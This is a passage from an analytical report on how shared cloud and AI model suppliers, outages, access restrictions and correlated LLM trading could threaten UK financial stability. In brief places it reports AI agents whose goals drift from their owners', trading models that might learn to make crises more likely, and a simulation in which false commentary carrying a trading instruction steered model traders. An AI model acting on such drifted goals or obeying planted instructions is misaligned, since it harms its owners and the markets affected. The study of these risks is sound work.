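The table also gives every bank equal weight. If bank 10 handled half of the country's payments, vendor F would be the most important vendor in the table, but it would not appear in a list of the top three by number of customers because it has only one. To find vendor F, a regulator would need to know which services each product supports, how much business passes through those services and how long the bank could manage without the product.

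The example is deliberately extreme. In CCAF's survey, 55% of technology vendors used AWS, so about three of six typical vendors would use it, not all six. A large cloud provider also has many data centres, which would not necessarily fail together. But half of the vendors is still a lot, and a bank choosing between them could not easily tell which ones used AWS.

The February minutes record one attempt to collect the missing information. The concentration workshop was working with the AI taskforce of the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which brings together UK financial firms and authorities, to make the AI supply chain more transparent. That means finding out which hardware, cloud services, data and foundation models each product depends on.

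### Whether competition is spreading supply

The market is arguably less concentrated than it looks, or soon will be. Many firms already use more than one model developer, as the overlap between OpenAI's and Google's customers shows. Firms that have connected two models to their systems should find it easier to move work between them. New developers can also win customers quickly. In the Cambridge survey, 15% of financial firms already used DeepSeek, which offers open-weight models. Even in cloud computing, the top three providers' share of mentions in the UK surveys fell somewhat between 2022 and 2024.

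The trade body techUK says UK finance does not need to own its technology as long as it controls that technology and has a choice of suppliers.

The case is stronger for models than for the cloud. A new model developer needs a lot of money and talent, but its customers can try the product in an afternoon. A new cloud provider has to build data centres and then persuade banks to move systems that may have taken years to set up. A wider range of models can also leave banks dependent on the same cloud provider. If vendors B, D and F in the example each replaced model Y with a different open-weight model, the ten banks would depend on four models instead of two. If the vendors ran the new models on cloud Z, all ten banks would still lose service whenever it failed.

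An open-weight model gives a firm the most freedom when the firm runs it on its own computers, or can at least move it from one cloud to another, because nobody can then withdraw or change the model without the firm's agreement. The June workshop's survey suggests that firms are mostly choosing software as a service instead. Its members reported greater reliance on this arrangement, in which the vendor runs the product on its own systems and the customer reaches it over the internet. A vendor may save money by using an open-weight model to provide such a service, but its customers have no copy to fall back on.

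## How a failure at a shared provider spreads through finance

When a shared provider fails, the financial firms that use it lose a computer service. This becomes a financial problem only if money or collateral then fails to arrive, someone runs short of cash, and the firms' customers and trading partners start to lose confidence. Most outages end well before that. Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reports that the Bank of England does not necessarily see a one-off outage at a single firm as a risk to financial stability, but thinks a failure that hits a systemically important firm, or several firms at once, could be one.

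### From a lost service to a shortage of cash

In a Bank of England speech in May 2026, FPC member Liz Oakes described how an outage can weaken a firm's finances. An outage can disrupt payments and settlement, stop a firm from sending or receiving collateral, or make it miss a margin call. Any of these can leave the firm short of cash. Worried customers or lenders may then withdraw their money, which makes the firm weaker when the next shock comes.

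Collateral is cash or bonds that a borrower or trader hands over as security. A margin call is a demand for more collateral, usually because prices have moved against the trader. The trader may have only hours to pay, which makes a computer fault expensive.

Suppose banks A and B run their payment software on the same cloud, while bank C uses a different one. At 9am the first cloud fails. A was due to pay C £500 million by noon, and B was due to pay C £300 million. C starts the day with £600 million and has to pay out £1 billion in the afternoon, including a £250 million margin call from a clearing house, a company that stands between the two sides of a trade and guarantees it. C would have ended the day with £400 million if A and B had paid, but it is now £400 million short, even though its own systems are working.

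A and B still hold the £800 million but cannot send it. C can borrow, sell gilts or hold back its own payments. On a quiet day it could probably borrow what it needs. In a week like that of September 2022, lenders would hold on to their cash, and C's sales of gilts would push prices down further. If C delays its payments instead, banks D and E will be short as well. C could also miss the margin call, which a clearing house can treat as a default. The clearing house would presumably hesitate to do so if it knew about the outage.

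C's trading partners can see only that C has not paid. They cannot easily tell whether it has a supplier problem or has run out of money. A's customers have been unable to check their balances since breakfast, and some may move their savings elsewhere as soon as the app returns, so A could lose cash after the outage is over.

If the cloud service comes back at 11am, C has no problem. How long the outage lasts and what people do during it each matter at least as much as the number of banks affected. A and B could ring C to explain, and C's lenders could agree to wait. Oakes says she has too often seen capable people who knew what to do in a crisis hold back for fear of blame. She also says the authorities have made clear that the duty to treat customers fairly should not stop a firm from first sending the payments that matter most for stability.

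### The October 2025 cloud outage

On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS) stopped services around the world. It began shortly before 8am UK time in US-EAST-1, a group of data centres in Virginia. The fault first affected DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. The cause was in the domain name system (DNS), which tells computers where on the internet to find a service. In MPA's *Lloyds, Halifax, HMRC all hit by massive Amazon problem*, Loughborough University professor Oli Buckley compares DNS to a phone book.

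AWS later explained that two of its automated processes had interfered with each other and left DynamoDB's entry blank in DNS, the internet's address directory. The database still worked, but other systems could not connect to it. *AWS outage sparks global disruption across banking & services* (Salmon, 2025) describes how the failure then spread to login systems and many other background systems. AWS repaired the entry in about three hours but needed about 15 hours to restore normal service, partly because the system that starts new servers had built up a backlog.

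The Amazon server outage disrupted more than 1,000 companies, according to *UK govt pressed on safeguards for financial firms after Amazon server outage* (Gerace, 2025). In Britain, these included Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland. The tax authority, HMRC, also had problems. The Independent reports that Downdetector, a website where users report faults, had 6,925 complaints about Lloyds at 9.31am. The three banks restored their services after several hours, the IET reports. The outage affected up to 25% of UK consumers, according to Retail Banker International.

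The three banks named in the headlines all belong to Lloyds Banking Group, so the outage looked more like one very large bank losing some of its services than several banks failing together.

The outage does not seem to have become a financial stability event. Customers could not log in, but there is no sign that Lloyds failed to pay other banks or missed a margin call. In terms of the example, A's app was down but A could still pay C. In its annual report on market infrastructures, such as payment systems and clearing houses, the Bank of England (2026) covers the period and says they supported markets through stress "without disruption". This is indirect evidence, because the remark is about volatile markets and geopolitical uncertainty rather than the outage.

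MPs were alarmed that a fault in Virginia could stop a British bank from operating. A bank can keep its data in London and still depend on a login system that runs somewhere else, and it may discover this only when the login system fails. Nine days after the Virginia fault, a bad configuration change at Microsoft's Azure cloud took down many more websites, including NatWest's.

### Faulty updates, attacks and precautionary shutdowns

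The best-known faulty update came from CrowdStrike, an American security firm that did not host its customers' systems. On 19 July 2024 it sent a defective file to customers who used its software on Windows computers. The computers crashed, and many crashed again every time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected. The London Stock Exchange's news service, which companies use to publish announcements that could move their share prices, could not publish for part of the day, although share trading continued.

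CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but that did not fix the computers that had already installed it. Staff had to repair many of them by hand, and some customers took days to recover. A bank that kept all its computers on its own premises could still have had all of them fail, so counting cloud customers would not have revealed this dependency.

The faster patching that the Bank expects will give suppliers more chances to make CrowdStrike's mistake, though most of them reach far fewer computers.

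A cyber-attack on a provider can look like an ordinary outage at first, but recovery is harder. A bank can usually reconnect after an accidental fault once the service is back, but after an attack it must first check whether the intruder is still there, whether anyone has altered its records, and whether the damage has reached its own systems. Payments fall due while it makes these checks. Oakes cites National Cyber Security Centre figures of over 200 nationally significant incidents in 2025, compared with 89 in 2024. These cover the whole economy, not just finance.

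A provider may also shut down a working service because it suspects an intruder, as in the FPC's middle scenario. This may well be the right decision, but the service then stays down until someone is willing to declare it safe, and that is much harder to predict than when a repair will finish.

If the provider stays online, each customer must decide whether to disconnect. If half the banks disconnect because they no longer trust the provider and the other half do not, payments that depend on both groups using it may fail, even though each bank made a defensible decision. Oakes says the authorities worked with firms on guidance about when to disconnect, after a 2024 test in which firms lost their link to the system that settles government debt.

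### When a supplier or a government withdraws access

A provider can stop serving a customer even when all its systems are working. It may close a product, end a contract or obey a government's demand to restrict access. In spring 2026, such a demand made it hard for UK banks to get Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding security flaws.

Anthropic released Mythos in April to a select group that included the American bank JPMorgan. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) quotes Pip White, the company's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe, promising access "in the next week". Six weeks later, UK banks still did not have it. Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says* (2026) reports Bailey's explanation that Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis but the plan had got caught up in a process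 with the US administration. By early June, about 200 firms had access, according to Fortune (2026).

The restrictions became much wider on 12 June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos 5 with more safeguards, meant for general use. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5.21pm Eastern time and also covered the company's foreign staff. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that day, including Americans.

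Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company argued that the technique it had seen exposed only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find.

Britain asked for an exemption, but Washington's answer was "zero chance", according to *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026). In late June the US government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the controls had been relaxed, and it restored Fable 5 worldwide, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

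In mid-July, the large British banks still had no date for access to Mythos. Harriet Rees, Starling Bank's chief information officer and a government adviser on AI, told Seers in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* that very few banks in Britain had it, mostly the UK arms of American lenders. Anthropic said it had begun releasing Mythos 5 outside the United States.

The long wait for Mythos was a different problem from the sudden loss of Fable 5, because UK banks without Mythos had no service to lose. They might find flaws later than JPMorgan did, but this disadvantage was probably limited because they had an alternative. EMARKETER's *OpenAI moves into UK banks as Anthropic restricts access to Mythos* reports that Santander and NatWest already had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and that OpenAI planned to extend access to Lloyds, HSBC and Nationwide.

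Fable 5's customers, by contrast, lost a product they were already using, with almost no notice. They could still use Anthropic's older models, which the order did not cover. Someone typing questions into a chatbot could switch in seconds, but a company that has built the model into its software has more to do. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out that requests to a model can come from internal tools and autonomous agents as well as from people. The company has to find all the sources of these requests, redirect the requests to an older model, and check that it does the job well enough.

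In April, the Bank of England (2026) told MPs that, on the evidence it had, firms had not yet adopted more advanced forms of AI in a way that would present systemic risk. Dependence has grown since. In November, PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic's Claude to Work* (2026) reported that Barclays was running 120,000 client emails a day through Claude. If Claude became unavailable and each email took a person one minute to handle, Barclays would need about 250 people working eight-hour days. This would be unpleasant and costly, but a bank can still make its payments with a backlog of emails.

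Wider access might not solve the problem, because the same models can help attackers. Bailey accepts that some restriction is an important part of managing the risk, and he wants governments to coordinate it. UK financial regulators sharpened their warnings about AI after the episode, according to *UK financial regulators' tone shifts on AI after frontier models access shock* (Figueiredo, 2026).

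### Whether a large cloud is safer than a bank's own computers

Cloud companies can fairly reply to much of this that banks' own systems also fail, and probably more often. Retail Banker International blames overloaded old systems for failures at Barclays, HSBC and other UK banks in early 2025, which disrupted payments for hundreds of thousands of customers. The FPC's March 2024 paper (reposted by PublicNow, 2024) also mentions a 2020 outage at Euroclear UK & International, which settles trades in British securities.

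In February 2025 the Treasury Committee asked nine banks and building societies about their IT failures over the previous two years. They reported at least 803 hours of failures in total, an average of roughly 45 hours per firm per year. That would be about 0.5% of the time if every failure had stopped the whole firm, but most were narrower. By comparison, AWS took 15 hours to recover in October 2025, about 0.17% of a year, and DynamoDB was unavailable for three hours, about 0.03%.

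For a single bank, then, the cloud may well be the safer choice. An illustrative calculation shows why the same choice can still be worse for the system. Suppose twenty firms run their own systems, and each is down 1% of the time for reasons that have nothing to do with the others. On average, 0.2 firms are down at any given moment. The chance that exactly five are down is the number of ways to choose five firms from twenty, multiplied by the chance that those five are down and the other fifteen are working:

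15,504 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 1.33 in a million

Adding the much smaller chances for six or more firms gives about 1.4 in a million for five or more. That is about 43 seconds a year.

If all twenty firms move to one provider that is down 0.1% of the time, each firm's expected downtime falls from about 88 hours a year to about nine, and the average number of firms down at any moment falls to 0.02. But all twenty firms now go down together, so the chance that all of them are down at a given moment is 1 in 1,000. The provider could be down for no more than 43 seconds a year to keep the total time with five or more firms down as short as before.

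The table adds some variations. All of its numbers are invented, and it assumes that providers and regions fail independently of each other.

| Arrangement | Average number of firms down | Chance that five or more are down | Chance that all twenty are down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own systems, fully independent | 0.2 | 1.4 in a million | practically zero |
| Own systems with one shared component | 0.2 | about 1 in 2,000 | about 1 in 2,000 |
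| One provider | 0.02 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| One provider, five firms in each of four regions | 0.02 | about 4 in 1,000 | 1 in a trillion |
| Two providers, ten firms on each | 0.02 | about 2 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Two providers, every firm able to use either | 0.00002 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

The assumption that firms fail independently matters most. In the second row, each firm is still down 1% of the time, but a component they all share, such as a security program, accounts for 0.05 percentage points of that. This raises the chance of losing five or more firms at once from 1.4 in a million to about 1 in 2,000. Moving everyone to one provider then only doubles the risk. After the CrowdStrike outage, it is hard to believe that the systems of twenty real banks are fully independent, so the first row understates the risk of the old arrangement.

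The result also depends on how bad it is to lose many firms at once. If losing twenty firms is exactly twenty times as bad as losing one, expected harm is ten times lower with the shared provider, because it depends only on the average number of firms down. But if harm rises with the square of the number of firms, losing twenty is 400 times as bad as losing one. The expected harm is then 0.24 for independent systems and 0.4 for the shared provider, so moving to the shared provider makes things worse. Nobody knows how fast harm rises, but the example of banks A, B and C suggests that it rises faster than the number of firms, since working banks can lend to one that is stuck but cannot do much if most of them are stuck.

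The calculation also leaves out duration. A provider that is down 0.1% of the time could have 105 five-minute interruptions a year, or one outage of nearly four days every decade. The short interruptions would hardly delay payments, but the long outage would cause several days of missed deadlines, after years in which the provider had looked extremely reliable.

### What backups, regions and second providers fix

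Backups protect a bank against data loss and some kinds of corruption. But the bank still needs somewhere to run its software, and restoring the data may take longer than waiting for the provider to recover. After an attack, the latest backup may contain the same altered records as the original. Bailey mentions one possible answer, a "bare metal rebuild", in which a firm reinstalls its systems from scratch in an isolated environment.

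Large cloud providers group their data centres into regions. A bank that can run in two regions should survive a fire or a power cut in one. Spreading banks across regions is less useful if each bank can run in only one. In the table, placing five firms in each of four regions makes it almost impossible to lose all twenty, but it raises the chance of losing at least five from 1 in 1,000 to about 4 in 1,000, because a failure in any of the four regions is enough.

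The regions must also be independent of each other. If they share a login or control system that is down 0.01% of the time, the chance of losing all twenty firms at once rises from 1 in a trillion to about 1 in 10,000. What happened in October 2025 is a reason to take this risk seriously. A faulty update sent to every region would also affect all twenty firms, and an order to cut off a customer applies wherever the customer's software runs.

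If a bank could switch instantly, a second provider would give it the strongest protection, as the last row of the table shows. But an instant switch requires both copies of a payment system to have the same records at every moment. If the second copy is a few minutes behind when the first fails, the bank may not know which payments it has already sent, and could send some of them twice. The bank also has to keep two versions of its software working and practise moving between them. Many firms will decide that this is not worth the money for an event that may never happen.

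Two providers can also fail together. Both may run the same security program, as could have been the case with CrowdStrike's. The four cloud providers that the Treasury designated in July are all American, so a US government order like the one in June could in principle apply to all of them. The Bank's 2026 exercises test a global disruption at one cloud provider while the others keep working.

A more modest option is to keep only the essential services running. Bailey says the Bank is considering whether firms should have a "stand-in facility", a separate system that can deliver a minimum level of service. Because it would do only part of what the firm's main system does, it could be simpler and share fewer components with that system. In the example, Bank A would need it to send one payment of £500 million to C before noon, even if the customers' app stayed down all day.

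## How firms using similar models come to act alike

Backup systems do not help when every firm's systems are working but all the firms are selling the same bond. Regulators usually call this herding, but the word covers several kinds of behaviour, and evidence about one kind may be of little use for understanding the others.

### Copying, reacting alike and making the same mistake

Suppose two fund managers sell shares in the same bank on the same morning. The second may have planned to keep hers, based on her own research, but sold because she saw the first selling and guessed that he knew something. This is herding in the strict sense, which Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, define as disregarding private information to follow the market.

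The managers may instead have reacted alike to the same news. The bank published poor results, both managers read them, and both would have sold even if neither could see the other's trades. Markets need this behaviour for prices to reflect news, but it can still do harm if too many people sell at once.

Both managers' models may instead have made the same mistake, misreading a change in the bank's accounting as a loss when the shares were worth keeping. Models can share a mistake because they learned from the same data, have similar designs or come from the same provider.

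A regulator would see two sales in the trading records in each case, but the remedies differ. Hiding each manager's trades from the other would stop the copying but would not address the other causes. Using different models might prevent a shared mistake. Nobody would want to stop people reacting to real news, though it may be worth slowing them down.

The Bank of England doesn't always separate these cases. In a letter reported in PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*, Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, uses "herding" to mean correlated behaviour. Most of the concern about AI involves common reactions and shared mistakes, which don't require copying.

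### How a small price fall becomes a large one

An invented example shows how this could happen in a market. Fifty funds each hold £400 million of the same shares, bought with £100 million of their own capital and £300 million of borrowed money. Every £1 billion of sales lowers the price by 1%.

Bad news lowers the share price by 1%, which costs each of the fifty funds £4 million. The funds use similar models, which all predict a further fall, so each fund sells £20 million of shares. These sales total £1 billion and lower the price by another 1%, bringing each fund's losses to nearly £8 million. Each fund's risk limit requires it to sell a quarter of its holdings once it has lost 7% of its capital. All fifty have now passed that limit, so together they sell about £4.7 billion more. This brings the total fall in the price to about 6.5%, and the funds' lenders may now want more collateral.

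If only ten of the fifty models had treated the news as a reason to sell, those funds would have sold £200 million of shares, the price would have fallen by another 0.2%, and no fund would have reached its limit.

Similar models start the selling in this example, but borrowing and risk limits cause most of the damage, much as they did among the LDI funds in 2022. The example also assumes that nobody steps in to buy. If some of the models had valued the shares above their price after the first fall, the resulting purchases could have ended the slide. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading, describes simultaneous stop-losses (automatic sales once losses reach a set level) as a plausible risk when firms use similar models.

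### Why a little correlation matters

The effect of similarity grows with the number of firms. Suppose each of n firms places one order a day, with purchases counted as positive and sales as negative. Each firm's order has variance s², so its standard deviation, or typical swing, is s. The correlation between any two firms' orders is r, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always move together.

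The variance of the total is the sum of the firms' own variances, plus a covariance of r·s² for each firm paired with each of the others:

n·s² + n·(n − 1)·r·s² = n·s²·(1 + (n − 1)·r)

The table applies this to 100 firms. Its last column shows how many unrelated firms would have an average order that varies as much as the average order of these 100. This number is n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)·r).

| Correlation between any two firms | Standard deviation of total orders | Equivalent number of unrelated firms |
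|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10s | 100 |
| 0.01 | about 14s | about 50 |
| 0.1 | about 33s | about 9 |
| 0.3 | about 55s | about 3 |
| 1 | 100s | 1 |

When firms trade independently, most of their purchases and sales cancel out. At a correlation of 0.3, the total swings more than five times as much, although no firm trades more than before. Increasing the number of firms to 200 at the same correlation doubles the standard deviation of the total to about 110s.

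A correlation of 0.01 is probably the most awkward in the table for a supervisor, because it would be almost impossible to spot by comparing two firms but makes the total swing about 40% more.

The formula describes only orders. How far those orders move prices depends on who is willing to take the other side. The formula also treats r as fixed, but firms that behave quite differently in calm markets may all sell when they need cash.

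### August 2007

Firms held similar positions long before language models existed. In August 2007 several American "quant" funds, which choose shares with statistical models, lost large sums in a few days. Many of them bet on some shares and against others to protect themselves from a fall in the whole market, and the American market ended that week slightly higher.

Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later reconstructed what probably happened. They calculated how a simple strategy of the kind such funds used would have performed. The strategy bought shares that had just done badly and bet against shares that had just done well. Without any borrowing, it would have lost nearly 7% over three days and recovered most of that on the fourth. They attributed this to at least one large fund selling its holdings in a hurry, perhaps to meet a margin call. The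 sales moved prices against every fund with similar positions, and some of those funds then sold as well to limit their losses.

The funds probably ended up with similar portfolios because they studied the same price data and published research. They kept their positions secret, so they could hardly have been copying each other's trades, and they had no AI provider in common. A bank that builds its own model to avoid depending on a supplier could therefore still end up with the same holdings as its rivals.

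The episode is better evidence about crowded positions and borrowing than about models making the same mistake. In Khandani and Lo's account, the trouble began when one fund needed cash, and the models had been choosing similar shares for years without a crisis. They inferred this explanation, since outsiders never saw the funds' trades.

Algorithms can also make prices fall much faster. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) cites the Flash Crash of 2010, in which trading programs with similar rules briefly wiped nearly $1 trillion off share prices.

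### The Bank's reasoning

In its April 2025 paper on AI, the Bank of England attributes similar trading positions to shared models and data, and to firms separately arriving at very similar designs, as the quant funds seem to have done. When prices turn, each firm considers its own losses but has little reason to consider how its sales will affect everyone else.

The Bank also draws on work by Jonathan Hall, a member of the FPC, who suggested that a market full of autonomous AI traders might absorb information better than a human one but cope less well with shocks. AI models may struggle most with events unlike anything in their training data, as financial crises often are. Separately, the Bank says trading models could learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely, even if the models are not alike.

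The paper also gives some reasons for optimism. Better risk management could leave fewer borrowers unprepared for price falls, and investment managers could use AI to tailor portfolios to individual clients, which would make investors less alike. The Bank doesn't estimate which effects will be larger. It shows that similar models could amplify a shock, but not that they would do so more than the human traders they replaced.

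Fourteen months later, Breeden (2026) put more weight on AI agents in *Agents of change*, a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra. She said that agents responding similarly to the same prompts or triggers could make markets more volatile in a crisis, especially if their goals had drifted from those their owners gave them. She also asked whether anyone could observe and contain what the models did together, a question that appeared again in the FSR a week later.

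### The slower form

Another AI Consortium workshop studied how AI might change the way trouble spreads between firms. According to the Bank of England's minutes for June 2026, the workshop distinguished between fast and slow contagion. Fast contagion could unfold within minutes of a provider outage. Slow contagion could come from correlated errors that build up across firms, and might become visible only when someone compared the firms.

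A market sell-off is as fast as an outage, but it can start while every provider is working. Problems from firms acting alike are more likely to develop slowly in lending and insurance, where it may take years to find out whether a decision was right.

Suppose ten lenders each lend £1 billion a year to self-employed people, and their credit models all use the same software component, which leaves out a common kind of debt. The models predict that 2% of the loans will fail, but 5% actually will. If a lender loses half the value of each failed loan, it will lose £15 million more on each year's lending than it expected. A large bank might not notice a loss of that size for some time. After four years, the ten lenders would have £600 million of unexpected losses between them.

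If only one lender had made this mistake, it would have been charging less than its rivals, and somebody might have asked why. Because all ten made it, each lender's prices look normal. When the losses appear, all ten stop lending to self-employed people at about the same time, so a reliable borrower who loses one lender can't find another.

Comparing the lenders' predictions, as the workshop suggests, would show that they were similar but not that they were wrong, because ten good models would also agree. To find errors, a supervisor would need to compare the predictions with actual defaults, or with a model built in a different way.

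The Bank's April 2025 paper describes much the same sequence and adds that the losses could damage confidence more widely. It compares the sequence to the 2008 financial crisis, when a collective mispricing of risk helped to inflate a debt bubble. The comparison is a good guide to how bad the outcome could be, but a poorer guide to whether AI makes such errors more likely, because the banks of 2008 mispriced risk together without it.

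A provider's update to a shared model can change many firms' decisions at once. Twenty insurers might use the same model to score flood risk, and an update could raise the scores for one town overnight. By the next morning, all twenty would be quoting higher premiums there or refusing to quote. If the new scores are wrong, it could take years of flood claims to prove it. Each insurer can see that its own prices have changed, but it may not know that the others' have too.

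The workshop's members also considered what might happen if millions of customers asked similar AI assistants whether their savings were safe. The answers might lead many of them to move their money on the same day, regardless of how the banks themselves used AI. Members advised against forecasting such events and preferred simulation exercises that explore how things could go wrong. The minutes contain their reasoning but no measurements of contagion.

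### Whether different models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared mistakes among large language models (LLMs), the text-producing models behind most AI assistants. The researchers used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

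On the smaller leaderboard, pairs of models agreed on 60% of these questions, compared with the 33% that would be expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the larger one, they agreed on 42%, compared with 13%. Random choice is a fairly low baseline, because a good exam question usually includes one wrong answer that is more tempting than the rest, to people as well as models. Where the answer key is wrong, every good model will give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

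Kim and colleagues also tested what makes models agree. Models agreed more if they shared a developer, but also if they were more accurate, even when they came from different companies. On the smaller leaderboard, a shared developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement was about 13 points higher. On the larger leaderboard the effects were closer, at about 7 points for a shared developer and 5 for accuracy. Firms that switch to a rival provider may therefore gain less independence than they expect, particularly if they all choose the most accurate models.

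A hiring simulation in the same study roughly indicates what could happen to loan applicants. Twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked people at random, about 0.3% would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% received none. Some of these applicants were no doubt unsuitable, but an applicant whom one model underrated could not count on a more accurate rating from another.

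Newer studies have looked at forecasts, which are closer to what investors do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three companies' models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were known. For each pair of models, the correlation between their errors was between 0.74 and 0.82. Part of this correlation comes from how error was calculated, as the forecast probability minus the outcome. Two forecasters who said 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors. The models may also have seen some of the outcomes in their training data.

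In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model traded on the answers to questions. Copies of the same model had an average error correlation of 0.68. The formula behind the table's last column gives 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68), so the ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they were right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy, which was right 70.2% of the time.

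*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) discusses research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that give different predictions for the same person. A bank could in principle choose a model partly because it differs from its rivals' models, but it has little reason to, since it would pay for the extra work and most of the benefit would go to everyone else.

### Whether AI traders copy each other

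Hansen and Lee, who work in the US Federal Reserve System, tested copying directly. They repeated an earlier experiment on financial professionals, using 32 AI agents instead of people, in four sessions of eight trading rounds. They averaged four language models' responses to get each agent's decisions.

The agents traded an asset that was normally worth 50. There was a 15% chance that an event had changed its value to either 0 or 100. If so, most traders received a private signal about which it was, which was right 70% of the time. They could also see the price and the earlier trades. Traders were using their private information if they bought on a good signal and sold on a bad one, and ignoring it if they took the same action in both cases.

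The AI agents followed their own signals in 97% of decisions, compared with 51% for the professionals. The professionals bought or sold regardless of the signal in 12% of cases, and the agents never did.

The models traded against the crowd because they overlooked the information in other traders' purchases. In one session, the earlier traders had mostly been buying and the price had reached 62. One model calculated that the asset would be worth 30 if it received a bad signal, so it would sell. Given the earlier purchases, the asset was worth about 83 even after a bad signal, so buying with the crowd was more profitable. When Hansen and Lee instructed the agents to make the most profitable decisions, the agents herded in 47% of cases.

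When a red signal meant good news and a green one bad news, the share of the agents' decisions that followed the signal correctly fell from 99% to 51%, and in 25% of cases the agents traded the wrong way on both signals. Many firms could share a weakness like this without knowing it.

The experiment is good evidence against copying, at least for those models and without a strong instruction to make money. It is much weaker evidence against correlated trading. Three of the four models followed their signals every time, so if they had received the same signal, they would have made the same trade. The agents acted differently because the researchers gave them different information. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a set of comments on the paper, Liu observes that almost all information available to AI is public, which makes it hard to say what private information would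 be in a real market. Liu also notes that the human results are from before 2009.

Later work suggests that AI traders' behaviour depends on how other traders behave. *Machine Spirits* (2026) tested frontier models in a small laboratory market with six traders and fifty periods. The models first traded on what the asset was worth, but switched to following the trend when the other traders did. In the example of the fifty funds, models like these might join a sell-off that someone else had started.

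### One model, thirty investors

An experiment published by the European Central Bank gives the best reason to doubt that users of the same model always act alike. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues created thirty investors in a mutual fund, all using the same version of DeepSeek's R1 model. Each investor could take a fixed sum now or stay for a return that depended on the fund's strength and on how many others left. The researchers gave every investor the same prompt and set the model to be as predictable as possible.

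All thirty investors left when the fund was clearly weak and stayed when it was clearly strong. In between, they split. At one level of strength, staying was worthwhile only if no more than about 13 others left. Some investors assumed the others would stay, some assumed they would leave, and some thought either equally likely. The model calculated the threshold almost perfectly, but tiny numerical differences between runs led it to reason differently about what the other investors would do.

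The split disappeared when the researchers gave each investor a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the fund's strength instead of telling them how strong it was. The investors then formed similar expectations about each other and used nearly the same cut-off to decide whether to leave or stay. Giving firms separate data may therefore not make them behave differently if the data all point roughly the same way.

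Anand and colleagues also tested Q-learning, an older technique in which a program learns by trial and error. Investors using it coordinated much better, but sometimes on the wrong choice. When the fund had some chance of failing, a few bad experiences taught them to leave even a strong fund, and they rarely tried staying again, which made Q-learning more dangerous than the language models in this test.

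### Simulated markets

The study by Ross and colleagues is the most direct test of how similar language models affect prices. They first gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, then compared what was left across all 21 pairs of models. What was left was more alike in pairs of more capable models, while sharing a provider made no statistically significant difference.

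Ross and colleagues conclude that using more providers would not deal with the main cause of the similarity. That is a strong claim to base on 21 pairs, especially as Kim and colleagues found a provider effect with far more models. The leftover trades also include responses to recent price trends and analysts' opinions, which two good models might sensibly respond to in the same way, so not all of these trades are mistakes.

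Adding more models could remove only about half of a single model's variation, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.5. If 100 firms' orders were that closely correlated, the standard deviation of their total would be about 70 times that of a single firm's order. Real orders would probably be less correlated, because the researchers averaged five answers from each model before comparing them, which removed some of the randomness.

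The researchers then let the models trade in a simulated market with one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The other traders bought and sold at random. As language models replaced these traders, the price followed the true value more closely. The models' similarity helped because they were all correcting the same pricing error.

In the last experiment, every AI trader received the same false commentary in every round, which claimed that the asset's stated value was 25–30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, the gap between the price and the true value was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Under the false commentary, between 42% and 68% of trades moved the price in the right direction, depending on the model, compared with all trades under ordinary mixed commentary.

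The test was severe because the models received unanimous commentary that included an instruction to trade on the lower value, whereas real news usually includes some disagreement. Each simulation also used only one family of models, so the experiment can't show whether a mixture would have been less affected. Still, it suggests that the models' shared information may matter more than their shared design, so a false story that reached every firm's model could lead the firms to act alike, whoever had built the models.

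Nagaraj and Lee, who also work in the Federal Reserve System, reach a similar conclusion mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026). They show that a shared foundation model creates a risk that remains however many agents use it. The numbers in their mathematical model are illustrative, so they don't measure the size of the risk. Their result is compatible with the reassuring experiment on copying, which Lee co-authored, because agents that never look at each other can still depend on the same flawed model.

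*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of the research, describes two other simulations. In one, with up to 1,000 agents, optimism spread until it produced bubbles. In the other, similar prompts led to similar trades. Economists could apply standard measures of herding to real trading records, but none of the studies in the survey had applied them to live trading by AI agents, so nobody has a good estimate of r for actual firms.

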